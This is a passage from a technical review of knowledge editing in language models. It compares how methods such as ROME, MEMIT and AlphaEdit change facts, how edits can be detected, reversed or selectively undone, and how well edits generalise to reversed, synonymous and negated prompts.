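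Their basic tool was early decoding. A transformer turns its final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token. Early decoding applies the same step to the output of a single attention block or MLP. The component is promoting "Shanghai" if the word's logit is positive and suppressing it if the logit is negative.

In the middle layers, attention mostly promoted the subject, "China" in this example. From the middle to the later layers, the MLPs promoted all three answers, whichever one the model was about to give. Around layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs began to suppress the answers already given.

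Early decoding shows what a component's output would favour, but not which part of the prompt caused it. Yan and Jia therefore repeated the noise-and-restore experiment behind ROME, adding noise either to the subject or to the previous answers. In both cases, the best restorations raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55, so the model depends on both the subject and the previous answers.

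Two more experiments separated these influences. Token Lens adds up only the information that attention takes from chosen tokens, such as an earlier answer, and decodes the sum. It showed that attention to an earlier answer suppresses that answer in the last layers. MLPs can't access earlier tokens directly, so Yan and Jia set the last token's attention to the chosen tokens to zero and measured how the MLPs' logits changed. The MLPs promoted the answers less without access to the subject. When they lost access to an earlier answer, they suppressed it less but also promoted the remaining answers less, so naming one city helps the model recall others.

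The evidence comes from two models of similar size, with one prompt template for each model and dataset. Yan and Jia acknowledge that early decoding is less reliable in early layers, and that they can't fully separate recalling a fact from amplifying one already recalled. They also studied only lists with three correct answers. Llama-3 gave three correct cities for 72.6% of countries but three correct songs for only 12.6% of artists, partly because exact matching rejected some nearly correct answers. Even so, four different experiments support the main finding that the model promotes answers it isn't about to give.

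### Would a list change the verdict?

RoundEdit scores only the first answer, so a prize that becomes less likely in first place may still appear later in a list. In an invented example about Uri Avnery's prizes, the model gives the Sokolov Award a probability of 0.10 and the Right Livelihood Award 0.05 before a round edit. The edit raises the Sokolov Award to 0.90 and shrinks every other probability in proportion, leaving the Right Livelihood Award at 0.0056. RoundEdit counts this drop as a loss, but a test that scored the whole list might not.

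Now suppose that the model names the Sokolov Award first, suppresses it completely and chooses the next item from what remains. The Right Livelihood Award's probability of coming second is then its probability of coming first divided by 1 minus the Sokolov Award's. This is 0.056 both before the edit (0.05/0.90) and after it (0.0056/0.10), so the list would be unchanged from the second item on. Real models don't suppress earlier answers this exactly, and the first answer also helps the model recall the next. But if competition is the only cause of the fall, the other answers' probabilities should clearly fall less with a list prompt.

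Asking the model for a list should also expose the damage in PEAK. If an edit has raised a related false answer above the true ones, then once the model suppresses the first answer, the false one is the next most likely and should appear in the list. A list could also reveal a failure that the first-answer probabilities miss. ROME alters the vector that the model computes at the subject's name, and attention reads information from there before every item, so the edit keeps promoting its object after the model has already given it. The model's ordinary suppression of earlier answers may be too weak to cancel this effect, in which case the model would repeat the answer instead of giving another.

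Preservation comes close to testing the second item, because the model is given the new answer in the prompt and has to produce another. This may be one reason MEMIT can score 100% on it while doing so badly in PEAK. But the two results come from different models and edits, and Preservation counts any one of the old answers as correct, so this comparison isn't enough to confirm that explanation.

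*COMPKE* (2025) comes closer to scoring whole lists. It defines an edit as replacing one set of objects with another, such as the actors in *Avatar*, and scores added and retained answers separately. But its questions require several steps of reasoning, so an answer may be missing because the model failed a step, not because it lost the fact. For a round edit, a plain list prompt would be easier to interpret. Researchers could ask for as many items as the unedited model can list correctly, then count the original answers that remain, the new false ones and any repeats. If the unedited model can list five of a person's prizes, asking for three would be too few, since leaving out two wouldn't show that the edited model had forgotten them.

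List prompts have drawbacks too. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models in the round-edit experiments, were not trained to follow instructions and may list answers poorly even before an edit. A single list also shows only whether each answer appears, so it could miss a small drop in an answer's probability. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores, which are based on probabilities, may differ from what a model writes.

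Asking about each answer separately, for example "Did Uri Avnery receive the Right Livelihood Award?", would avoid competition between answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that this kind of question can give a different result from open generation: after fine-tuning had updated a fact, a model could generate only the new answer but still judge both the old and the new one correct. That is a failure if the edit was meant to replace the old answer, but it is the intended result if the edit was meant to add another. A test that looked only at the first answer the model generated would have recorded the old one as lost.

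## Can the original fact be restored after an edit?

Anyone who kept a copy of an edit's weight change can subtract it to restore the original fact. Without that copy, success depends on the model and the editing method. Deleting the strongest components of the edited matrix restored the original model's next token for 94% of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, but for only 63% of those to the newer Qwen2.5-7B. Re-editing the model with the original answer as the target often works about as well. These results suggest that an edit masks the old association without erasing it, though this is partly a result of how editing methods change the weights.

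### Subtracting a stored change

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *OneEdit*, built this kind of subtraction, which they call rollback, into an editing system. The system pairs a language model with a knowledge graph, a database of fact triples. Before each edit, it looks up the subject and relation in the graph. If an earlier edit left a different object there, the system subtracts that edit's weight change, makes the new edit and updates the graph. Zhang and colleagues cite the knowledge distortion found by Li and colleagues as one reason not to stack edits of the same fact. They argue that storing the changes takes little space compared with the 30 GB or more of graphics memory that the main editing methods need for a 7-billion-parameter model.

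Rollback subtracts the first weight change, which restores the original weights apart from rounding. Using it for the second half of a round edit would make that step trivial, because every measure of distortion would be zero.

Subtraction is exact only if nothing else has changed in the meantime. Suppose ROME edits one fact with key k₁ and then another with key k₂ in the same matrix, and someone later subtracts the first change, Δ₁. ROME had computed the second change so that the layer would output v₂ for k₂ while Δ₁ was in place. Without Δ₁, the output becomes

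v₂ − Δ₁k₂.

The difference should be small for unrelated subjects. But two facts about the same subject share a key, so for them Δ₁k₂ is the entire shift that the first edit made. Rolling back an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city could therefore spoil a later edit to its height. OneEdit's rollback formula has no term that corrects for this.

With ROME, rolling back an old edit before editing the same fact again also helps less than it may seem, because the new edit replaces the old target value anyway.

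The main limit of rollback is that it needs a record, and someone who downloads a tampered model has only the edited weights.

### Deleting the strongest directions

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this harder case in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, using a method that doesn't need the original weights, the editing prompt or any information about which fact changed. The method relies on the idea that an edit has to be strong to make the model produce the new object instead of the original, and so should stand out in the edited matrix.

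To find it, they use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each uᵢ and vᵢ is a vector of length one. The term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ takes the part of an input that lies along vᵢ, scales it by the singular value σᵢ, and produces an output along uᵢ. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The matrix that ROME edits has 1,600 such terms, or directions, in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

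ROME's change is a rank-one matrix, so a strong edit should closely resemble one of the first terms. Youssef and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. The similarity between ROME's change and the first term averaged 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, but only 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, where the next three terms resembled the change more than the first did.

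The reversal then takes three steps.

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the edited matrix.

2. Delete the first k terms.

3. Put the sum of the remaining terms back into the model.

The procedure involves no training. Youssef and colleagues tested it on 310 facts from CounterFact, ten for each of 31 relations, with one edit per model. Reversal accuracy is the share of prompts for which the most likely next token matches the original model's, and editing accuracy is the share for which it still matches the edited model's. The table gives both as percentages for ROME edits. Its last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's next-token distribution, in nats, before the reversal and after deleting 15 terms.

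| Model | Reversal accuracy, k = 1 | Reversal accuracy, k = 5 | Best reversal accuracy, k up to 15 | Editing accuracy at that k | Divergence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.10 | 91.29 | 94.52 (k = 11) | 1.29 | 6.04, 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.26 | 77.42 | 80.00 (k = 14) | 2.26 | 11.57, 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.48 | 66.77 | 80.00 (k = 15) | 6.45 | 10.07, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.94 | 56.77 | 62.90 (k = 10) | 27.42 | 8.99, 1.53 |

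On GPT-2 XL, one deletion is nearly enough to restore the original fact, and after 15 the whole distribution is almost the same as the original. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, more than a quarter of the edits survive. Finding the best number of deletions, k, also requires a comparison with the original model, which a real user wouldn't have. This hardly matters for ROME, since 15 deletions work about as well as the best k in every model.

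The reversal also seems to do little harm to the model's other abilities. On six tests of language understanding and general knowledge, Llama-3-8B scored about the same after the reversal as it did with the edit in place.

#### How much of the fact comes back?

A matching next token doesn't always mean that the fact has returned. One edit changed the writer Concha Espina's place of death to Melbourne. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL continued "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 84 on". After the reversal, it continued with "the age of 87 on". The first token is "the" both times, so the reversal counts as a success, even though the age changed and neither continuation gives a place of death.

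The divergence is a better guide because it covers all possible next tokens, including the first tokens of the correct answers, and it allows a rough comparison with the round edit. Suppose that the correct answers together hold 20% of the probability, as in the invented Biden example, and that each begins with a different token. The unrounded divergence for GPT-2 XL is 0.009 nats, so the divergence between the answers' original and new shares is at most 0.009/0.20, or 0.045 nats. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on which the distortion score D is based, is about a quarter of this. D would then be at most about 1 on the scale that Li and colleagues appear to use, compared with 7.78 and 14.86 for their ROME round edits on the same model. The comparison uses different facts and 0.009 is an average, so this gives only an order of magnitude. But it suggests that, on GPT-2 XL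 at least, removing a ROME edit disturbs the other correct answers less than editing the model back to a single correct answer.

#### Methods that spread the change

Recovery is weaker for methods that change several matrices. Youssef and colleagues applied the deletions to all of the edited matrices at once.

| Method | Model | Terms deleted per matrix | Reversal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 74% |
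| MEND | GPT-J | 1 | 71% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 54 | 75% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2,162 | 64% |

With MEND the choice of k matters a great deal. Deleting a second term cuts reversal accuracy on GPT-J from 71% to 11%.

AlphaEdit makes its changes outside the directions that old keys use, and Youssef and colleagues think this makes the edit less prominent. The best result on Llama-3-8B required deleting 53% of the directions in each of five matrices. Deleting so many directions hardly isolates the edit's trace, and surprisingly, the model still gives the original next token in most cases.

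Another experiment supports the idea that prominence makes an edit easy to undo. Youssef and colleagues trained part of the model to name an edit's object from the edited weights, without any prompt. The trained model named the object for 99% of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, but for fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit edits on either model they tried. They attribute the high scores mainly to edits making their objects too probable, which is the overfitting that the EVOKE benchmark measures. Edits that overfit in this way are therefore easier to detect and remove.

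Removing an edit is also easier than recovering the original answer. After the best reversal of MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5-7B, the model still gave the edited answer in 6% of cases, returned to its original token in 55%, and gave a third token in the remaining 39%.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the strongest directions removes every edit in the matrix, including any that someone wants to keep. Jiang and colleagues propose a method that undoes only chosen edits. It needs a list of the subjects and relations to undo, and a reworded prompt for each one. They expect a separate detection method to supply the list. Their method doesn't need the original model or any information about the other edits.

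The method keeps the strongest directions (256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in the larger models) but weakens parts of them. It multiplies each entry of their vectors uᵢ and vᵢ by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.9. It then scales each vector back to its original length, so the gates can change only its direction.

Training adjusts the gates so that the model's next-token distribution on the chosen facts matches that of a reference model. Since the original model isn't available, the reference is the edited model with all of those strongest directions deleted, following Youssef and colleagues. The gates are also trained to change the layer's output as little as possible at every token except the last token of the subject's name, where locate-then-edit methods write their edits. Small random changes to the subject's key during training help the result carry over to other wordings.

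For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also re-edited the chosen facts with AlphaEdit, in the same layers as the original edits. The target of this re-edit was the reference model's whole next-token distribution, rather than the single object used as the target in the second half of a round edit.

#### Re-edit against reversal

In the main experiment, the researchers made 100 edits to a model, then undid 50 of them together. The table gives results for CounterFact on reworded prompts. Each score is the percentage of next tokens that match the original model's for the undone facts, or the edited model's for the 50 facts left edited.

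| Model and editing method | Undone facts: before | Undone: reference | Undone: re-edit | Undone: reversal | Kept facts: re-edit | Kept: reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 21 | 95 | 85 | 96 | 85 | 74 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 33 | 83 | 81 | 84 | 96 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 31 | 84 | 81 | 84 | 94 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 24 | 63 | 65 | 62 | 84 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 28 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 91 | 84 |
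| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 21 | 61 | 59 | 59 | 77 | 55 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 26 | 51 | 51 | 50 | 79 | 57 |

Reversal clearly beats re-editing only in the first row. In the other rows, the two are within three points of each other on the undone facts, and re-editing always preserves more of the remaining edits.

These scores come from only two runs of 50 facts each. Together the runs seem to cover all 100 edited facts, since the scores before undoing match those from an experiment that undid each fact separately. If so, the 11-point gap on GPT-2 XL is 11 facts, which is probably more than chance, and the one-point gap for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B is a single fact.

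The low scores in the last row are probably due more to the target than to either method of undoing an edit. Both methods try to imitate the reference model, which agrees with the original on only 51% of these facts. MEMIT on GPT-J is an even worse case, where the reference scores 40% on CounterFact and the edited model already scores 35%. Someone who still had the original model's next-token distributions could re-edit toward those instead, which might work much better. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reference limits their method.

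The results differ on zsRE, the question-answering dataset. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, re-editing restored 99% of the original tokens and reversal restored 97%, but re-editing kept only 47% of the other edits intact, compared with 77% for reversal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repeated subjects are part of the reason, which makes sense because facts about the same subject share a key.

All of these scores were measured on the same kind of reworded prompts that guided the reversal. On the exact wording of the original edits, reversal restored 59% of the original tokens for ROME on GPT-2 XL, up from zero. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 46%. Part of the edit therefore remains when the model is given the original edit prompt, even though the edit is mostly gone on reworded prompts.

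#### The closest relative of a round edit

A round edit uses the same method in both directions. Jiang and colleagues also tried this, re-editing with the original editing method instead of AlphaEdit, and report that AlphaEdit did better in most settings. For GPT-2 XL edited by ROME, re-editing with ROME left 77% of the other edits' next tokens unchanged, compared with 85% for AlphaEdit. The spread between the two runs was large, about ten points for ROME, so this difference is uncertain.

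This experiment measures damage to edits of other facts and doesn't score the other correct answers to the same question, so it isn't a round-edit test. But its target, a whole next-token distribution, is relevant to the round-edit results because it includes the first tokens of all the correct answers, each with roughly its original probability. The re-edit therefore neither targets a single answer, as a plain round edit does, nor evens out the answers' probabilities, as a multi-label edit does.

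On GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, re-editing with AlphaEdit reduced the divergence from the original distribution from 3.18 nats to 0.13, and reversal reduced it to 0.02. On zsRE, re-editing did better than reversal, leaving a divergence of 0.19 nats compared with 0.39. A second edit can therefore bring a model close to its original distribution if it targets that distribution. This supports the view that much of the distortion in a round edit comes from targeting a single object instead, though a direct test would have to run both kinds of re-edit on the RoundEdit items.

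#### After a thousand edits

The more edits a model contains, the harder it is to undo some without damaging the others. Jiang and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL with SimIE, which adjusts a series of ROME edits so that they behave more like one batch, and then tried to undo 50 of them. Reversal restored 92% of the original tokens but kept only 36% of the other edits intact. Re-editing restored 78% of the original tokens and kept 75% of the other edits.

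For Llama-3-8B after 1,000 MEMIT edits, re-editing restored none of the original tokens and reversal restored only 30%, with a large difference between runs. The edits had moved the model very far from the original, with a divergence of 17 nats. Even so, the reference model matched the original on 63% of the undone facts, so more of the original answers were recoverable than the selective methods recovered.

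### Forcing the first word

The gates are trained only on the next token, but many answers are several tokens long. To test whether this training is enough, Jiang and colleagues forced the edited model to start with the original model's first token, then let it continue on its own. They compared up to ten further tokens with the original model's continuation. The table gives the percentage of first tokens that match without forcing, then the percentage of later tokens that match with forcing.

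| Editing method | GPT-2 XL | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0, 39 | 5, 55 | 0, 54 |
| SimIE | 0, 37 | 5, 57 | 1, 54 |
| MEMIT | 7, 57 | 5, 52 | 0, 49 |
| AlphaEdit | 0, 47 | 5, 57 | 0, 56 |

The edited and original models almost never begin with the same token, but they agree on 37% to 57% of the continuation once the first token is fixed. One reading is that the edit mostly changes the first token and leaves the rest of the old answer in place. If so, the model still has everything it needs to produce the original fact.

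Alternatively, the forced word may determine what follows, regardless of what the model associates with the subject. In one example from Youssef and colleagues, the original GPT-2 XL answers a question about the headquarters of the Hellenic Army with "Athens, Greece." A model that has just produced "Athens" is likely to add "Greece" even if it stores no facts about the Hellenic Army. Jiang and colleagues hypothesized something similar, that the first token largely determines the rest of a factual answer. Their result supports their decision to train on the next token alone, but it is consistent with both readings.

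The size of the agreement is also hard to interpret, because once two models choose different tokens, their texts usually stay different. If the models agree on each token with a fixed probability until they first differ, and never match afterwards, an average agreement of 50% over ten tokens corresponds to about 87% at each step. The full range of 37% to 57% corresponds to about 81% to 90%. The raw scores may therefore understate how alike the models are. The scores also vary a lot between runs. If this test, too, used two runs, the spread given for ROME on GPT-2 XL implies that one scored about 27% and the other about 52%.

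Forcing a word that fits both the original and the edited answer would be more informative. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the original model would have said that the tower stands in "the heart of Paris". The word "the" doesn't favour either city. If the edited model went on to name Paris, the edit would have changed little beyond the first word. If it named Rome, the edit would still be affecting the output several tokens later. The editing method ROME should often lead the model to name Rome, because later tokens can still draw on the altered vector at the subject's name. Many of the original answers begin with words like "the" or "a", so Jiang and colleagues could test this by scoring those cases separately.

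It would also help to make the original model start its answer with the edited model's first token. If the original model continued from "Glasgow" much as the edited model does, the agreement in the table would mostly come from the forced word.

### Was the old association overlaid or erased?

The best evidence that the old association survives an edit comes from a deletion method that uses no information about it. Youssef and colleagues removed directions from a matrix without using the prompt, the subject or the original answer, and GPT-2 XL again gave Athens as the location of the Hellenic Army's headquarters. The procedure couldn't have supplied "Athens", so the edited model must still have contained whatever produces that answer, and in that sense the edit had overlaid the old association.

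The form of a ROME edit is enough to show, without an experiment, that the edit can be reversed and can't erase much. ROME adds a single rank-one matrix, Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, to W, so the edited matrix gives exactly the same output as the original for every input q with kᵀC⁻¹q = 0. In GPT-2 XL, inputs to this matrix have 6,400 dimensions, and the edit leaves the output unchanged along 6,399 independent directions. Someone who knew the direction C⁻¹k would need only the 1,600 numbers in Λ to recover the original matrix, which has about ten million entries, from the edited one.

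The reply is right about the matrix as a whole, but a particular fact may not return. Ordinary training also changes weights by addition, and deleting a few directions can't undo it. ROME edits are easy to remove because each adds one large, simple component. ROME overwrites the layer's old output for this subject, which is where the method assumes the fact is stored. Deleting the strongest direction removes the new value, along with any part of the original matrix that lay in the same direction, but it doesn't restore the old output.

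The old answer must therefore come from somewhere else. Part of the old output may survive in the weaker directions, or other layers may supply the fact once the edited layer stops promoting its replacement. The second explanation would fit the AlphaEdit results, where Llama-3-8B often produced its original next token even with more than half the directions removed from five matrices. It would also mean that the association was never stored only at the edited layer. Deleting the entire edited matrix would help separate these explanations, because if the old answer still returned, the model could produce it without that matrix.

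The weaker recovery on newer models and with multi-layer methods could mean that these edits overwrite more of the old association. It could also mean that deleting hundreds of directions damages the original answer along with the edit. Youssef and colleagues tested deletions on unedited matrices, but only up to 15 directions. Across the 16 settings from 0 to 15 deletions, unedited GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different five-token continuations per passage, compared with 2.46 after an edit. Small deletions therefore do little harm to an unedited model, but the effect of large ones was not tested.

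The missing control is to delete the same 2,162 directions per matrix from an unedited Llama-3-8B and measure how often its next-token predictions match those it made before the deletion. If they matched about 64% of the time, the reversal of AlphaEdit would be recovering as much as this method allows, and the edit might have erased nothing. If they matched 95% of the time, the method would be failing to recover much of the old association, either because the edit had overwritten it or because part of the edit was still in place.

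## Does an edit reach beyond the wording it was trained on?

An edit usually carries over to close rewordings of its prompt but seldom much further. On GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT failed every test that reversed an edited relation. On three of four datasets, edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly gave the new answer even when the prompt ended in "is not". The old answer can also come back when the surrounding text points to it. Two groups of researchers conclude from such results that edits change word patterns rather than knowledge. But several of the tests require more than the new fact implies, and most don't compare edited facts with facts the model learned in training.

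### Pairs of edits that should interact

Li and colleagues built a companion to RoundEdit called ConflictEdit. Each item has two consecutive edits, and the second is meant to override something the first introduced. The reverse and composite examples below are theirs, and the coverage example is adapted from the composite one.

| Type | First edit | Second edit | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
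| Coverage | Language of *Hamlet*: English → French | Language of *Hamlet*: French → German | What language was *Hamlet* written in? | German |
| Reverse | Marie's husband: Pierre → Jacques | Jacques's wife: Marie → Maurice | Who is Jacques the husband of? | Maurice |
| Composite | Language of *Hamlet*: English → French | Language Shakespeare wrote in: French → German | What language was *Hamlet* written in? | German |

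A composite edit also depends on a tied fact, which neither edit in the pair should change. Here, the tied fact is that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's. Li and colleagues drew the pairs from Wikidata, using logical rules to find relations that reverse or combine. They kept a composite pair only if the model could already produce its tied fact. They tested GPT-J on 2,500 pairs of each type.

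The Conflict Score is the percentage of pairs for which the new fact ends up more probable than the old one, meaning the one that the first edit wrote. In the reverse example, the old fact's probability is that of "Jacques" after "Marie's husband is". The new fact's probability comes from one of two prompts:

- In explicit mode, it is the probability of "Maurice" after "Jacques's wife is", the prompt of the second edit.
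- In implicit mode, it is the probability of "Jacques" after "Maurice's husband is", a prompt that neither edit used.

In the composite example, both modes compare "German" with "French". Explicit mode takes the probability of "German" from the prompt about Shakespeare, and implicit mode takes it from the prompt about *Hamlet*, so only implicit mode tests whether an edit affects prompts other than its own. The table gives percentages for GPT-J, including the share of probability that the second edit removed from the old fact in reverse pairs and from the tied fact in composite pairs.

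| Method | Coverage | Reverse, explicit | Reverse, implicit | Old fact removed | Composite, explicit | Composite, implicit | Tied fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.60 | 4.16 | 97.20 | 96.68 | 88.92 | 89.97 |
| MEND | 95.88 | 88.92 | 6.40 | 60.72 | 83.04 | 73.52 | 42.95 |
| ROME | 99.80 | 56.84 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 77.60 | 29.24 | 81.02 |
| MEMIT | 99.64 | 55.16 | 0.00 | −1.18 | 75.48 | 49.28 | 64.51 |

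The coverage scores show that all four methods can overwrite an earlier edit to the same subject and relation. Reverse pairs are far harder. The explicit scores of ROME and MEMIT are probably close to chance rather than signs of partial success, because explicit mode compares two edits to different subjects. If the second edit doesn't affect the first, both new objects have a high probability after their own prompts, and either could be slightly more probable.

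A score of 0.00 in implicit mode doesn't prove that nothing carried over. The first edit made "Jacques" very probable after "Marie's husband is", while no edit has targeted "Maurice's husband is". If the second edit raised the probability of "Jacques" after "Maurice's husband is" from almost nothing to 30%, the pair would still fail. The fall in the old fact's probability is better evidence. For ROME it was 0.06%, so the second edit had practically no effect on the model's answer for Marie's husband.

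Fine-tuning failed differently. It removed 97.20% of the old fact's probability, but the new fact became more probable than the old one in only 4.16% of pairs. Spillover may explain this, since fine-tuning in the EVOKE tests made the edit's object likely even on questions about other subjects. If the second edit made "Maurice" likely after any question about a spouse, "Jacques" would lose probability after "Marie's husband is" without gaining any after "Maurice's husband is".

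#### Why a subject key misses the reversed question

ROME attaches the second edit of the reverse pair to the key for Jacques. Implicit mode compares prompts that begin with Maurice and Marie. Their keys should overlap little with the key for Jacques, so the edit hardly changes the layer's output for those prompts. The edit makes the model produce "Maurice" after "Jacques" without making it produce "Jacques" after "Maurice".

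The result therefore depends on which name comes first. To illustrate the problem, Li and colleagues use the prompt "Jacques is the husband of", which begins with the edited subject. ROME is more likely to change the answer to that prompt, but the score doesn't use it.

The same design also makes an edit too broad, so that it affects other facts about the same subject. Earlier methods do poorly when a test keeps the subject and changes the relation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which proposes an editing method that selects individual neurons, attributes these results to an "excessive focus on the subject."

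Li and colleagues reply that language models are bad at reversal in general. They draw on a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". If they are right, an edited fact would behave much like a fact that the model was trained on in only one direction.

This reply works less well for facts that training text states in both directions. The training text probably includes both "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "the capital of Canada is Ottawa", and an edit that replaces only one of these leaves the model with conflicting accounts of the same fact. The reply explains why this conflict arises but doesn't resolve it.

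#### High composite scores without an inference

The strongest apparent evidence in ConflictEdit that an edit can have consequences is fine-tuning's 88.92% on composite pairs, but this score probably doesn't reflect inference. To infer the language of *Hamlet* from Shakespeare's language, the model needs the tied fact that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. The second edit removed about 90% of that fact's probability, so the model can hardly have reasoned from it.

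Spillover would again explain both figures. If the second edit made "German" likely after nearly any prompt, "German" would overtake "French" as the language of *Hamlet*, and *Hamlet* would become less likely as the answer for Shakespeare's notable work. To distinguish spillover from inference, one could ask the model for the language of plays by someone else, such as Molière. If it answered "German" for those too, the high score would be a side effect of spillover.

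ROME's 29.24% is harder to explain, since an edit to Shakespeare's key shouldn't change the answer for *Hamlet*. Shared surnames in some of the items may partly explain it. In the item that Li and colleagues print in full, the first edit gives Mary Leakey a new spouse and the second gives her son Philip Leakey a new father. ROME computes its key at the last token of the subject's name, and both names end in "Leakey". Their keys probably overlap more than those of two unrelated people, so an edit to Philip could change the answer about Mary. Items about family relations would often pair people who share a surname.

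The Leakey item also shows that the expected answer doesn't always follow from the edit. The item counts a model as correct if it concludes that Philip's new father is Mary's spouse, but someone who learned that Philip had a different father wouldn't conclude that his mother had a different husband. Similarly, Shakespeare could have written *Hamlet* in French and other plays in German. A low implicit score can therefore include cases where the model correctly avoided a bad inference.

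### Do edits change knowledge or token patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct argument for the string-level reading in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. According to the knowledge neuron thesis, a model recalls facts from its MLP weights as if from a key–value memory. Much of the support for this thesis comes from editing, because changing those weights changes the facts the model states. Niu and colleagues reply that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", which influence the words a model produces but don't amount to knowledge.

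They first studied grammar, using a method designed to find the neurons behind a fact. They looked for neurons in BERT, a model that fills in blanks, that affect the choice between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those"). They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The method identified the plural neuron for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those", and setting its activation to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely.

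The neuron's behavior doesn't exactly match the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely. English allows "scattered rioting", but "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to respond to which words tend to appear together. Suppressing it also rarely reversed the model's choice of word (in at most 5.2% of the test sentences).

If the same technique finds and changes a grammatical pattern as readily as a fact, its success with facts doesn't show that the weights it changes store knowledge. They could still contain knowledge, since the same layers could hold both facts and grammatical patterns. The neuron experiments also used a weak editing method. In results that Niu and colleagues cite, it succeeded on between 1.66% and 47.86% of factual edits, so its failures may not apply to ROME.

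*Knowledge Localization* (2024) is less radical. It treats the assumption that researchers can localise a fact as a simplification of a broader assumption, which it calls query localization, and uses the broader one to design a method for modifying knowledge.

#### Symmetry and synonyms

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B with two new criteria. The first is symmetry. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". They built 703 such items, plus 234 in the opposite direction, where the edit makes Ottawa the capital of Italy and the model should name Ottawa when asked for Italy's capital.

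The second criterion is that an edit should extend to synonyms. The test uses 568 statements about people's fields of work and converts each field into an occupation. After an edit changes "philosophy" to "linguistics" in "Anaxagoras works in the field of philosophy", the model should assign a higher probability to "linguist" than to "philosopher" when asked what Anaxagoras is.

ROME succeeded on more than 96% of the edits in every setting, but its symmetry and synonym scores were much lower. After the edit to Canada's capital, GPT-2 XL's output still described Ottawa as a capital and placed Rome in Italy. After another edit changed the answer for who should treat a toothache to a lawyer, the answer for "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" was still a dentist.

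The toothache example follows from ROME's use of a subject key. "Tooth pain" is a different string with a different key, so we wouldn't expect the edit to affect it unless the two keys overlap. A person who learned that lawyers treat toothache would immediately infer that they treat tooth pain.

The symmetry test counts an edit as successful only if "Canada" becomes more probable than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". But the edit doesn't involve Italy, so a model could consistently treat Rome as the capital of both countries. Both answers would then be correct, yet the model would pass only if the new one displaced the old one. This contradicts the idea behind RoundEdit, which treats such displacement as damage. It would be fairer to check whether "Canada" becomes more probable relative to countries that are still wrong answers, or whether it becomes less probable after "Ottawa is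 the capital of".

The synonym test has a flaw specific to ROME. The test's prompt is "{subject} is a", sometimes with an adjective such as "famous". ROME's search for the new value penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "{subject} is a", so an edit can score well only by changing almost exactly the predictions that the penalty is meant to preserve. A low score shows that the penalty works, and is weaker evidence of whether the edit could have carried over without it. Asking which subject Anaxagoras taught would avoid the problem.

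Neither flaw affects a simpler test from Yao and colleagues, cited by Niu and colleagues, which measures whether a model's answers reflect a consequence of the edit. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about the city where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of rewordings but only about 50% of these questions about consequences.

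### What happens after "not"?

A still simpler test keeps the same subject and relation and adds one word. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to replace French with English as the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. They then prompted the models with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edit changed the fact, the model should name a language other than English.

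They also ran the test in reverse, training the edit on the statement that her mother language is *not* English and then asking what it is. They made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100, using nine editing methods, and counted how often the model answered with exactly the edit's object. The table shows the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
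|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

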